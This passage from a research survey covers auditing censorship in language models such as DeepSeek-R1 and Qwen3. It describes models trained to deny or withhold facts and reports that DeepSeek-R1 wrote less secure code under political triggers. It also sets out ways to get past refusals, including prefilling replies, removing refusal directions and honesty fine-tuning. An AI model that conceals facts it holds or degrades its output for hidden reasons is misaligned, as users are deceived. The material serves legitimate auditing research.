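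Within the sensitive group, suppression was most frequent for legal institutions, politics and ideology, and historical events. The researchers found none for technology and science or for the environment and rural issues, though these two categories together contain only 37 topics. This pattern doesn't depend on the neutral group, and general difficulty with Chinese news would not obviously produce it.

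Qiu and colleagues also passed R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, and used V3's answers as the standard for what R1 should have said. R1's actual answers referred less often to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation than V3's did. But *R1dacted* found that V3 censored 13.4% of the questions that R1 had censored, so V3's answers may omit some of the same facts, and this method can't detect omissions that both models share.

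The two studies of R1 differ on how often the model produces any reasoning to compare. In *R1dacted*, R1 skipped its reasoning on nearly all of the questions in Chinese. Qiu and colleagues, also working in Chinese, found on-topic reasoning for all but 12 of their topics. The difference may arise because an invitation to comment on a social issue triggers the stock reply less often than a pointed question does, or because of the service that ran the model. Either way, an auditor can't count on finding the missing fact in R1's reasoning.

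Missing reasoning could be a clue to censorship. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested this on 300 replies from the distilled 70B version of R1, half of them refusals. Reasoning was missing from 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the replies without reasoning were refusals. The others included short harmless answers and long ones that followed the official line. An auditor could use missing reasoning to choose which replies to read closely, but not as proof of censorship.

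### Finding topics without a list

All the comparisons so far start from a list that someone else compiled. Ahmed and colleagues used lists of blocked keywords, and both studies of R1 relied on China Digital Times. These lists reflect what outsiders saw disappear from the Chinese internet. They probably miss facts that censors removed before anyone archived them, and facts that a company suppresses on its own initiative. An auditor who compares a model's answers about Tiananmen and Gwangju can't learn from that test whether the model also censors an unlisted event.

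Rager and colleagues try to make the model supply the list. Their method requires the ability to write the first words of the model's reply, which some commercial services allow and anyone running published weights can do. It works in a loop:

1. The auditor asks about a sensitive topic and starts the reply with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes". The model continues the list.
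2. A program takes up to ten items and removes those that repeat earlier finds.
3. For each new item, the model writes six requests about it and then receives those requests as a user would send them. If it refuses at least half the time, the item counts as forbidden.
4. A randomly chosen forbidden item becomes the starting point for the next round.

The third step tests each item separately to remove any the model made up. A model will continue a list of forbidden topics even if it has none, and the opening words may push it to invent them.

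The researchers checked the loop on Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose developers published the data that taught it to refuse. The data cover 36 topics. The loop found 30 of them according to the paper's breakdown (31 according to its abstract), while simply asking the model which topics it avoids found 28 with fewer prompts. The difference was larger for the distilled DeepSeek model, where the loop found the topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and direct questions did not.

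This last result fits poorly with the 0.15% censorship rate that *R1dacted* reports for the same distilled model. One possible reason is that *R1dacted* averages over about 10,000 questions, most of them on international affairs, Taiwan and other broad subjects, while the loop concentrates on whatever the model refuses. The few refusals *R1dacted* recorded in the distilled models were mostly about Tiananmen. A model that refuses only a handful of topics will look almost uncensored on average, even though an auditor who knows those topics and asks about them will find many refusals.

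Perplexity, an American AI company, had retrained the distilled DeepSeek model to answer political questions and found no censorship on a fixed set of test questions. Rager and colleagues also used the loop on this model and found that a compressed copy, whose weights had been rounded to save memory, refused questions on topics sensitive to the Party, while the uncompressed model did not. Perplexity's test had missed this difference.

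The crawler's third step looks for refusals, so it misses topics on which the model gives the official account or denies having any record. If a developer trained a model to conceal topics in these ways, the crawler would not confirm them, even if the model named them in the first step.

### Deliberate topics, accidental languages

The choice of topics in the Chinese models looks deliberate. The clearest evidence comes from Dai and colleagues, who asked every model to repeat the same pages of text. On topics sensitive in China, DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages, GPT-4.1 refused 4.9% and GPT-5 refused 0.4%. Gaps in DeepSeek's training data can't explain its refusals, because the prompt contained the text to repeat. The comparison can't show whether the developer put the rule in the model or in a filter.

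Differences between languages are harder to attribute to a plan. If companies censored mainly for readers at home, their models should be most restrictive in the home language. The Russian models fit this pattern, but DeepSeek-R1 fits it only in part. It censored nearly everything in Chinese and much less in Farsi, but it was also very restrictive in English, which a policy for domestic readers would hardly require. *R1dacted* suggests that censorship rates may depend on how much emphasis each language received in training. If so, DeepSeek-R1 censored less in Farsi because its developer had paid little attention to the language, not because anyone had decided that Farsi speakers could have the information.

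Western models probably picked up censorship by accident from their training text. Ahmed and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers use for training, for 326 sites known to follow Chinese information controls, and found text from 325 of them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic haven't published the training data of the models in the study, so the link to any one model is an inference. Simplified and Traditional Chinese text also differ in quantity and in their writers' culture, and both differences could affect the answers.

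The same may be true of some gaps in Chinese models. Alibaba's censored Qwen3 models occasionally gave Casademunt and colleagues correct answers, and nothing suggests that Alibaba wanted them to. Comparison tests on present models therefore depend largely on unintended leaks that developers have a reason to fix.

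## How far concealment training spreads across languages and wordings

To stop a censored model from leaking a fact, a developer has to keep that fact out of its answers in every language and wording. Nobody appears to have published the results of training a model to conceal a political fact in all languages and then rerunning the comparison tests on it. The best available evidence comes from unlearning, because researchers there often test for the removed facts in languages and wordings that the training left out.

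### Why unlearning is a fair but imperfect stand-in

Unlearning and censorship training both fine-tune a model to stop stating a fact it knows, while trying to leave the rest of its knowledge alone. The unlearning in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to censorship. The researchers taught models facts about fictitious authors from TOFU, a widely used set of invented biographies, then trained them to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer. The resulting models deny knowing what they have learned, much like the model that claims to have "no record" of 1989. Their internal states suggest that this training suppressed the facts without erasing them, which makes it a case of concealment.

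In some ways, these studies make uniform concealment look easier than it would be for a censor. The models saw most of the facts only briefly, during fine-tuning, and often in one language. The events of 1989 appear in training text in many languages, so they are probably harder to suppress in every language and wording.

Other differences make concealment look harder than it would be for a censor. Unlearning researchers want the model to behave as if it had never learned the fact, while a censor may settle for a refusal or the official account. Researchers also tend to train in a single language to see how far the effect spreads, while a censor can train in all of them. Most of the models studied have only 3 to 9 billion weights, and concealment might be easier or harder in larger ones.

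### What remains in 174 languages

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, built the widest test so far. It covers 174 combinations of a language and a script, so Simplified and Traditional Chinese count separately. There is little digital text for 101 of them. The researchers used three small multilingual models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B) and proceeded as follows:

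1. They fine-tuned a model on a set of mostly invented facts in one language.
2. They trained a reference copy on the same data without the facts they meant to remove.
3. They trained the first model to unlearn those facts in the same language, and stopped once it had closed at least 95% of the gap to the reference copy in that language.
4. They tested for the facts in the other languages.

An auditor of a commercial model rarely has such a reference copy.

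For the main results, the researchers didn't grade the models' answers. They supplied each question with its correct answer and recorded how likely the model considered that answer, on a scale from 0 to 1 that adjusts for length. From these likelihoods they calculated residual access, the share of the fact that is still available:

*R* = (*p*U − *p*O) / (*p*FT − *p*O)

Here *p*FT is the likelihood after fine-tuning, *p*U after unlearning, and *p*O in the reference copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct answer in Spanish has a likelihood of 0.60 after fine-tuning, 0.35 after unlearning and 0.10 in the reference copy. Then *R* is 0.25/0.50, or 0.5, so half of the access remains. The reference copy scores above zero because a model can guess some answers, such as the genre a novelist writes in. Removal is 1 − *R*, which the paper gives as a percentage.

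Skow and colleagues compared three unlearning methods. SimNPO and GradDiff train the model to assign less probability to the correct answer, while RMU disrupts the internal states the model computes when processing text about the facts.

| Method | Removal in the training language | Mean removal in other languages | Other languages with at least 90% removal | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
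| SimNPO | 97.2% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

An auditor who tested the RMU-trained model only in the training language would conclude that it no longer had the facts. In the other languages, the model kept more than a third of its access to them on average, and about three quarters in the language where the most access remained.

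GradDiff's mean removal of 110.5% is possible because removal exceeds 100% when the correct answer becomes less likely than it is for a model that never saw the fact. In the invented Spanish example, if unlearning had pushed the likelihood down to 0.05, *R* would be −0.05/0.50, or −0.1, and removal would be 110%. GradDiff therefore pushed some languages below this baseline while leaving others well above it. Nearly 29% of the other languages fell short of 90% removal. Suppression this strong also imitates ignorance poorly, because the model would guess right less often than one that never saw the fact.

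A model can keep a large share of its access to a fact in another language and still have little access. Fine-tuning in one language raised the likelihood of the correct answer by 0.82 in that language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both question and answer were. Only about half of the other languages (53.5%) gained enough to meet the researchers' threshold for usable access. If a model could barely access a fact in Wolof to begin with, half of that access may never produce a correct answer in Wolof.

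For each method, the researchers also identified the language in which each of 70 unlearned models kept the most access. With RMU, it was Russian in 27 models and English in another 10. With SimNPO, no language came up more than five times, and the most frequent was Kannada. An auditor who doesn't know how the developer trained the model therefore can't rely on a short list of weak languages. With GradDiff, training in one language removed the excess access in every language that qualified for the comparison in 12 of the 70 models, although nine of those 12 were Llama models, in which the facts had spread to the fewest languages to begin with.

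### Scripts and wordings

A change of script can limit how far training spreads as much as a change of language can. Skow and colleagues trained a model to unlearn facts using Hindi questions written in Latin letters, with the answers in the native script, Devanagari. For a question about the genre an invented author mainly writes in, the likelihood of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari.

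The pattern recurred when the researchers ran the experiment 16 times, across two model families and two unlearning methods, with each script used in turn for training. Suppression was far stronger when the auditor's question was in the script used for training. For SimNPO, the extra suppression averaged 6.05 on a logarithmic scale, which means the likelihood fell by a further factor of about 400.

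Other work finds a weaker barrier between scripts. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) reports that unlearning with romanised Hindi carried over to Devanagari better than unlearning in English did, with similar results for Chinese and pinyin, its Latin spelling. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), Llama 3 underwent unlearning in English, then passed the paper's test of forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi, but failed it in Devanagari.

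An unlearned model passes that test if a statistical comparison detects no difference between it and a reference model without the facts, at a threshold of *p* = 0.1. Because the outcome is only pass or fail, two scripts with similar results can land on opposite sides of the threshold. The size of the effect in Skow and colleagues' experiment is more convincing.

The evidence on wordings is limited. The benchmark has 25 paraphrase types, but one is the unchanged question, used as a control, and the ranking of what remains accessible after unlearning covers only nine. Paraphrases that change a modal verb, such as "can" or "would", ranked first for all three models. After unlearning with SimNPO, they gave the correct answer a higher likelihood than a competing paraphrase did 67.6% of the time, down from 77.7% before unlearning. These wordings were therefore already the most effective, and unlearning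 slightly reduced their lead. The ranking also doesn't measure how much access any wording leaves.

One example shows that wording can matter. After unlearning, the correct answer had a likelihood of 0.827 when the prompt was "Tell me the full name of the author born in Baku…" and 0.621 when it was a reordered "What is the full name…" question. Both likelihoods are high, so an auditor could probably have obtained this fact with either wording.

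In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a question seldom helps recover an unlearned fact. They taught Llama 3.1 8B facts about real events that postdate its release, such as Hurricane Helene in 2024, and used six methods to make the model unlearn them. They compared the trained questions with three new wordings of each. On average, access with the new wordings differed from access with the trained ones by −3.7 to +1.6 percentage points, and most of the differences were negative for languages outside the training. The two studies are compatible if a few facts remain easy to reach in some wordings while most do not, since an average would hide those few.

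These paraphrases all ask for the same fact in slightly different words. None changes the purpose of the request, as the history-class timeline did, or sets a task that requires the fact without asking for it, like dating the diary. An auditor can conclude that small changes of wording are a weak tool against this kind of training, but can conclude much less about reframing or neutral tasks.

### The choice of training language

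Concealment also spreads further from some languages than from others. Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 7B a set of facts in one language, trained it to answer "I don't know" in the same or another language, and then asked for the facts in the language it had learned them in. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely its answers match the true ones in meaning.

| Language in which the model learned the facts | Language of the "I don't know" training | Score before | Score after |
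|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 93 | 3 |
| English | German | 93 | 76 |
| English | Chinese | 93 | 86 |
| German | English | 90 | 49 |
| Turkish | English | 99 | 44 |
| Russian | English | 95 | 85 |
| Chinese | English | 82 | 82 |

Suppose a model learned about 1989 mostly from English text and its developer trained the denial only in Chinese. The third row is the nearest match, and its English answers barely changed. The 7-point fall is within the 9-point margin of error, so there may have been no change. An auditor who asked such a model in English would get the fact.

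Each of the five sets of facts covers only two authors, so the individual scores are rough, but the larger gaps are well outside the margins of error. Concealment training in English removed about half of the model's access to facts learned in German or Turkish, while training in German or Turkish removed less than a fifth of its access to facts learned in English. Chinese was an exception, since training in English did not reduce access to facts learned in Chinese.

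Other studies find the same imbalance. In Lizzo and Heck's experiments, training in English tended to spread to other languages more than training in those languages spread to English. They suggest that the cause is the large share of English in the models' training text. Shao and colleagues report an extreme case for one of their six methods. After unlearning in Bengali, answers in English still scored 0.519 for overlap with the correct answer, but after unlearning in English, answers in Bengali scored 0.009. A developer who tested only one direction would badly misjudge the other. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that most of the effect stays in the training language, with partial transfer between similar languages such as English and French.

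Lizzo and Heck also report that most unlearning methods fail outside the training language. This is weak evidence about how concealment spreads, because nearly all of these methods failed the same test in English after training in English. Only their own method, which finds and removes the part of the weights that carries the facts, passed in English.

Shao and colleagues' model had learned the facts in all ten languages of the study. After unlearning in one of them, the mean overlap score in the other nine fell from 0.766 to between 0.04 and 0.16, depending on the method. The paper calls this drop incomplete because scores in the language used for unlearning were lower still. But a copy of the model that never learned the facts scored 0.208, higher than the other nine languages' average under every method.

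The methods did this partly by damaging other knowledge. For each event the model was meant to unlearn, the researchers chose a similar one it should keep, such as Hurricane Milton for Hurricane Helene. With SimNPO, the model's answers about these similar events were as good as before in the training language, but their mean score in the other nine languages fell from 0.763 to 0.433.

Such damage would interfere with the Gwangju control. If training a model to hide Tiananmen also worsened its answers about Gwangju in Bengali, an auditor would find both events missing from its Bengali answers and might attribute this to the model's poor Bengali. To avoid this mistake, the auditor could add questions on unrelated subjects, which the training is less likely to have affected.

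A developer who wants to censor only readers at home has to keep the censorship from spreading to other languages. Shao and colleagues also tried to remove facts in one language while keeping them in the other nine, and none of the six methods succeeded. Even with the best method, the mean score in the languages that should have kept the facts fell from 0.807 to 0.179. These methods make it hard either to remove facts from every language or to limit the removal to one. This fits the view that many differences between languages in today's censored models are unintended results of training.

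### Training in several languages at once

A developer with enough translators, or a good translation model, can train in more languages. Skow and colleagues tested how much this helps in a second experiment. It is closer to the Tiananmen case because the models learned each fact in six languages. The researchers used three sets of six languages and trained the models with SimNPO to unlearn the facts in one, two or three languages of a set.

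After concealment training in one language, 72% to 88% of the access to the fact remained in the other five languages, depending on the model and the set, when averaged over the choice of training language. Training in three languages cut the remaining access in the other three to between 17% and 52%. In a follow-up test, choosing the three training languages with the paper's selection method instead of at random reduced the remaining access by a further 7.8% to 27.3%.

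These remainders look much larger than those Shao and colleagues found after training in one language. A likely reason is that Skow and colleagues stopped training as soon as the training language reached its target. A developer who keeps training past that point may spread the concealment to more languages, but with more damage to the model's knowledge of related topics.

Skow and colleagues also trained models in all six languages at once. For this comparison, the models wrote answers, and a second language model judged whether each answer was readable and gave the whole fact. The figures are averages over nine models.

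| Training languages | Answers that gave the whole fact | Gibberish answers | Fall in likelihood on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

The main drawback of training in more languages is unreadable output. Models trained in six languages answered questions about the unlearned facts with gibberish more than five times as often as models trained in English alone. The effect on retained knowledge is less clear. According to the paper's main text, training in all languages does more damage to it. That is true compared with training in the best three languages, but the damage was practically the same as after training in English alone.

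"All" here means six languages. No model in this study was trained in 174 languages, and the figures don't show whether gibberish would keep rising or level off beyond six.

A censor could probably avoid much of the gibberish. SimNPO makes the correct answer less likely without training the model to give another answer. Xiang and colleagues used "I don't know" as a replacement partly to prevent such failures, and a censor would use a denial or the official account. Unreadable replies to questions about 1989 would also reveal the censorship if the model answered questions about Gwangju fluently.

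After training in all six languages, 13.7% of the answers still gave the whole fact. Some of these may be lucky guesses, but the comparison includes no rate for a model that never saw the facts. The stopping rule also contributed, because training ended once 95% of the gap in likelihood had closed, and a determined developer would continue. Still, the result shows that a model can come close to an ignorant model's average likelihood and give the fact away in about one answer in seven.

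Two results from Lizzo and Heck favour the developer. When they trained models to forget facts in all but one of the study's languages, forgetting in the remaining language was better than after training in a single language, whichever language they left out. Forgetting also spread better across languages in newer models than in older ones. Llama 4 improved on Llama 3, and Mistral's Magistral improved on its earlier Mixtral. If models keep getting better at connecting knowledge across languages, training in a few languages may reach the rest more reliably.

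### A general habit may spread further than a single fact

The unlearning methods above mostly target particular answers. A developer could instead teach the model a general habit, such as declining any question about a sensitive period of history, and there is evidence that habits transfer between languages more easily.

The nearest political evidence is in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025). They trained two models toward more left-wing or right-wing views, using only English party manifestos, then asked for the models' opinions in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The opinions shifted almost uniformly in all five. Xiang and colleagues used the same training method for "I don't know" answers, and the effect on other languages was patchy. The difference may be because an opinion is a broad tendency, while denying a fact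 involves one specific answer. But Weeber and colleagues studied only opinions, and their five languages are closely related and well represented in training text.

Research on refusals gives stronger evidence that concealment training could spread across languages, which would make the auditor's job harder. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how models refuse dangerous requests in 14 languages. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests. They call this difference a refusal direction, a pattern that accompanies refusing. When they removed the English direction, the models largely stopped refusing in the other languages too. Removing directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai had the same effect. The models therefore appear to use one refusal mechanism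 for all of these languages.

If political refusals work in the same way, a developer who trains them in one language could get them in many others without further effort. The model might then refuse to discuss Tiananmen in English, Chinese and Thai, and a cross-lingual comparison would show no difference.

A shared mechanism doesn't ensure that every language triggers it. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 25% in Japanese and 82.9% in Yoruba, a West African language. Wang and colleagues explain that models are often poor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones outside English. The model can refuse in Yoruba but often doesn't detect that a request is harmful. Political topics may be easier to detect, since a name such as Tiananmen looks much the same in many languages, but this is a guess.

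Ivanova (2026) found further limits in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, which tested Qwen2.5 14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, languages with little training text. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Strengthening the English refusal direction cut compliance to about 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik didn't reliably control refusals in any language she tested, including their own. She concludes that the refusal direction's universality is a matter of degree. Her evidence comes from one model and three languages, and no native speaker checked the translations.

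Both studies concern safety refusals, which are overt. It is an open question whether a false "I have no record" would spread through the same mechanism. Xiang and colleagues' results suggest that it may not, at least when the training covers only a few facts. If concealment does spread as refusals do, the remaining leaks would be mainly in languages the model handles badly, where it is also least likely to have the fact in a usable form. An auditor could get around this by asking in Tajik and requesting the answer in English, since Skow and colleagues found that facts carry over much better when only the question changes language.

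### The auditor's odds

Let a route be one combination of question language, answer language and wording. With 174 languages and scripts for the question, the answer in the same language, and 25 wordings, there are 4,350 routes. Suppose the developer's training closes all but a share *f* of them. If the auditor picks *q* routes at random, then

probability of finding at least one open route = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*q*

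Even if concealment is nearly uniform, an auditor who tries enough routes will probably find an open one. If 2% of routes are open, 50 tries have a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of finding at least one, and 150 tries have a 95% chance. If the developer cuts the open share to 0.2%, the auditor needs about 1,500 tries for the same 95% chance, which is still far fewer than the over 156,000 answers that Noels and colleagues collected.

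The 2% is an assumption, and the rate under current methods seems to be higher. After training in six languages, 13.7% of answers still gave the whole fact. A censor has many facts to hide, and if each question about a different fact had a 13.7% chance of revealing it, 21 questions would give a 95% chance of at least one leak. In the benchmark, 29% to 82% of languages fell short of 90% removal, but these shares are less suitable for this calculation because a model that still assigns the fact some likelihood in a language may never state it in an answer.

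An open route may leak the fact in only some answers. If it does so in half of them, the chance of a leak per try falls to 1%, and 150 tries have a 78% chance of producing at least one. Lucky guesses don't count as leaks, and a model that doesn't know the fact but mentions soldiers in 8% of its answers would do so about 12 times in 150 tries.

The formula assumes random choice, but auditors tend to try many wordings in a few languages they can read. Suppose the leaks are concentrated in three of the 174 languages and scripts, where every wording works, which is again about 2% of the routes. An auditor who uses 150 tries to test 50 wordings in each of three randomly chosen languages has only about a 5% chance of finding a leak. Testing one wording in each of 150 languages would almost certainly find one. The Hindi experiment and the concentration of RMU's failures in Russian suggest that leaks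 do cluster by language, and rewording a question has recovered little in comparison. An auditor with a limited number of questions should therefore try more languages and scripts before trying more wordings.

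## Tests outside the ordinary question and answer

A model that gives the same censored answer about 1989 in every language may still reveal the concealed fact when nobody asks for it. Concealment training mostly uses conversations in which a user asks a question and the model replies. An auditor can therefore set a task that needs the fact only as an intermediate step, or use a setting unlike those conversations.

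### Tasks that need the fact

In June 1989, the Chinese Communist Party dismissed its general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, and the European Community stopped selling arms to China. Suppose an auditor asks a model to put both events on a timeline and explain what connects them. The connection is the crackdown. Zhao had opposed martial law, and the European governments were reacting to the killings. A model that hides the killings consistently has three options:

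1. It can invent another connection, such as a trade dispute. The auditor can check this against the governments' public statements.
2. It can deny or misdate one of the two events, although neither is a secret.
3. It can say that it sees no connection, and so fail a task it would manage for other events.

The first two options add new falsehoods, which the model then has to maintain. If it blames a trade dispute, the auditor can ask which goods were involved and who negotiated. The third option avoids this but makes the model less useful.

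A model that never learned about the killings might also guess at a trade dispute or find no connection, so only a correct and detailed answer shows that the model knows about them.

In a translation test, the auditor supplies the text, so a model that leaves a shooting out of a translated article has visibly falsified it. But a faithful translation doesn't show that the model already knew about the shooting.

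The existing evidence on neutral tasks is mostly of this second kind. *R1dacted* asked DeepSeek-R1 to summarise or translate 1,965 articles from China Digital Times, which had first been translated into English, and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. The paper reports no censorship in either task. DeepSeek often refused to repeat sensitive pages when Dai and colleagues asked it to, but a filter in the service may explain those refusals.

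*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* reports a similar result for classification. Chinese models refused 42% of anti-government requests in English that only expressed a view and had little potential to mobilise people. In a separate task in Chinese, the researchers asked models to classify such requests without answering them. The three models that completed the task without refusing correctly labelled 95.2% of this milder criticism as non-mobilising. These models can evidently judge political material, so a failure to understand it doesn't explain the refusals well. Neither study tests whether a model will use a hidden fact that the prompt leaves out.

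### Reaching a fact by inference

Unlearning research comes closer to that test. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made three models unlearn facts with six methods, then asked questions that needed those facts as a step. For example, they asked a model that had supposedly forgotten that Louis Joseph was a French citizen which continent he held citizenship on, without mentioning France. They also tested five other forms of reasoning, including elimination, where the model rules out alternatives until one remains, and backward reasoning, where it works from a consequence that didn't happen to a cause that can't have happened either.

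The table shows accuracy after unlearning with NPO as a share of accuracy before unlearning. NPO is closely related to SimNPO, the method used in the language tests.

| Model | Direct questions | Chains | Backward questions | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 39% | 73% | 69% |
| Qwen3 14B | 72% | 75% | 48% | 95% |
| Qwen3 32B | 41% | 34% | 58% | 84% |

An auditor who asked the Llama model only direct questions would conclude that it had lost most of the facts, yet it kept more than two thirds of its accuracy on elimination questions. Two other methods that also train directly against the facts produced a similar pattern. The remaining three methods gave less consistent results. With one of them, Llama answered backward questions better after unlearning than before. An auditor who doesn't know the developer's method should therefore test several forms of reasoning.

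These percentages probably overstate how much knowledge remained, because they don't account for guessing. If a model got 90% of the elimination questions right before unlearning, and a model without the facts would get 40% right by ruling out unlikely answers, perfect erasure would still leave 44% of the earlier accuracy. Skow and colleagues' measure of residual access corrects for this by subtracting what a model without the facts would achieve.

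Blocking every route to a piece of knowledge can weaken a model's general reasoning. The method that removed the most knowledge of the Wikidata facts from Llama also cut its score on a general reasoning test to 49.9% of the original. Another method kept 99.2% of the score but left much of the knowledge in place.

A developer could screen questions instead of changing the weights. *Breaking Chains* (2024) proposes splitting a complex question into simple ones and checking how uncertain the unlearned model is about each. High uncertainty suggests that the complex question depends on a removed fact. A company could run this check on its own service, but someone who downloads the weights would not have to use it.

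### When political words disturb an unrelated task

A task can also reveal censorship even when the model doesn't need the hidden fact to complete it. The main evidence comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike is an American cybersecurity company with a commercial interest in such findings, and it published this one on its own website. Its researchers gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and varied one line about who the code was for, such as a company based in Tibet. They tried 121 versions of this line and ran each combination of task and line five times, or 30,250 prompts per model. They used the published weights, so no outside filter affected the results.

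Without any such addition, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs had serious security flaws. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, puts the figure for a Western open model at 16%. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%, an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate. CrowdStrike rounds the 43% up to "almost 50%" and gives "up to 50%" as its headline figure.

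Each version of the line produced 250 programs. If the baseline also used 250, the gap has a *z* of about 2.2, which would be fairly convincing for a single planned comparison. But with 120 versions to compare with the baseline, chance would produce about two gaps this large in the same direction. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, made the code significantly less secure. That would be stronger evidence than the single Tibet figure, but CrowdStrike gives no separate rates for these groups and doesn't say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

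A language model judged the code and agreed with a human on about 91% of a sample of 85 programs, so its errors are about as common as the effect. These errors could produce the gap only if the judging model wrongly flagged code from political prompts more often than code from other prompts, and the sample is too small to rule this out.

DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that "Falun Gong is a sensitive group" and planned the program in detail, then apologised and declined in its reply. A model that had never come across Falun Gong would have no reason to treat the name this way, so the behaviour shows that DeepSeek-R1 associates the name with political risk, though not which facts about the movement it has learned.

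CrowdStrike doesn't claim to know why the code got worse, but it thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely and suggests that training on the official line taught the model negative associations with these names. The distilled 70B version often showed a larger effect than R1, although *R1dacted* found that this version hardly censors political questions. The drop in code quality may therefore have little to do with whatever makes R1 withhold facts.

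### Changing the setting

Casademunt and colleagues tested whether changing the setting gets a censored model to reveal facts it withholds. They worked mainly with two of Alibaba's open-weight models, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 VL 8B. Their 90 test questions cover 12 topics, including Tiananmen, Falun Gong and Xinjiang.

To build an answer key, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model without this censorship, each question 20 times. They split its answers into single facts and kept the more than 1,500 that appeared at least three times and passed a check by another model. For a question about how people in China remember the events of June 1989, the key includes candles, the Goddess of Democracy and the image of the man facing the tanks.

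Each censored model then answered every question ten times under each method. Another language model marked whether each answer stated, omitted or contradicted each fact. A fact counted as revealed if more of the ten answers stated it than contradicted it.

| Method | Access the auditor needs | Facts revealed, Qwen3 32B | Facts revealed, Qwen3 VL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Chat | 68.8% | 26.5% |
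| Instruction to be honest | Chat | 76.1% | 26.9% |
| Sixteen answered questions placed first | Chat | 85.9% | 49.7% |
| Auditor writes the start of the reply | Control of the reply | 77.4% | 36.7% |
| Text completion without the chat format | Raw text input | 85.1% | 60.9% |
| Model continues the user's message | Raw text input | 53.6% | 18.4% |
| Refusal direction removed | Weights | 85.7% | 42.5% |
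| Internal states pushed toward truthfulness | Weights | 84.9% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning on general honesty | Weights or a fine-tuning service | 77.3% | 73.2% |

In text completion, the model continues a document in which an uncensored system answers the question. Developers train models to continue text before training them to hold conversations, so concealment learned in conversations may not apply here. This method needs no training data or access to the model's internal states.

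Each of the sixteen examples paired a question about a common misconception with the model's own correct answer. Their honesty may matter less than their number, since filling the conversation with ordinary chat also helped. But in a trial on ten separate questions, the benefit shrank with 32 examples. Casademunt and colleagues suspect that several of the best methods work by weakening the model's ability to hide information.

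Asking the model to write the next user message worked less well than ordinary chat. The smaller model usually stopped after a few words, while the larger one went on to write the assistant's reply, which was still censored. Adding random noise to the internal states barely helped, and letting the model reason before answering made little difference.

The two best methods that don't need the weights also worked on much larger models from three companies. One of these models is MiniMax-M2.5, from the Chinese developer MiniMax.

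| Model | Ordinary chat | Text completion | Sixteen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% |

None of the methods eliminated falsehoods. Even with the sixteen examples, 13.1% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contradicted at least one fact.

### Why unrelated training cannot supply the facts

Honesty fine-tuning raised the share of facts that the smaller Qwen3 model revealed from 26.5% to 73.2%, the largest gain for either Qwen3 model. The training data was unrelated to the censored topics. In each example, an assistant answered a question, sometimes under instructions to mislead. The user then asked whether the answer had been fully honest and unbiased, and the model learned to assess it truthfully.

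A model can't learn the date of a dissident's arrest from such exchanges. If it gives the date correctly only after this training, the date must already have been in its weights. The training data also came from Qwen3 32B, which is itself censored, so the data couldn't have introduced facts from a Western model.

Casademunt and colleagues also prepared a set of 1,800 questions on censored topics, with answers by GPT-4.1 mini. A model that improved after training on this set could have learned the facts from it, so the improvement would not be evidence that the model already knew them.

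Guessing is another possible explanation, since a model that writes more will also get more facts right by luck. But guessing should also produce more contradictions, and in the smaller Qwen3 model the share of facts contradicted on balance fell from 43.8% to 20.2%. A stricter test would be to give the same training to a model that never learned the facts and check that it does not improve.

The training data may not need to be about honesty. Training on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced its answers with ones from DeepSeek. They suggest that the original answers may have moved the models toward non-Chinese values. The auditor can still draw the same inference as long as the data doesn't contain the facts.

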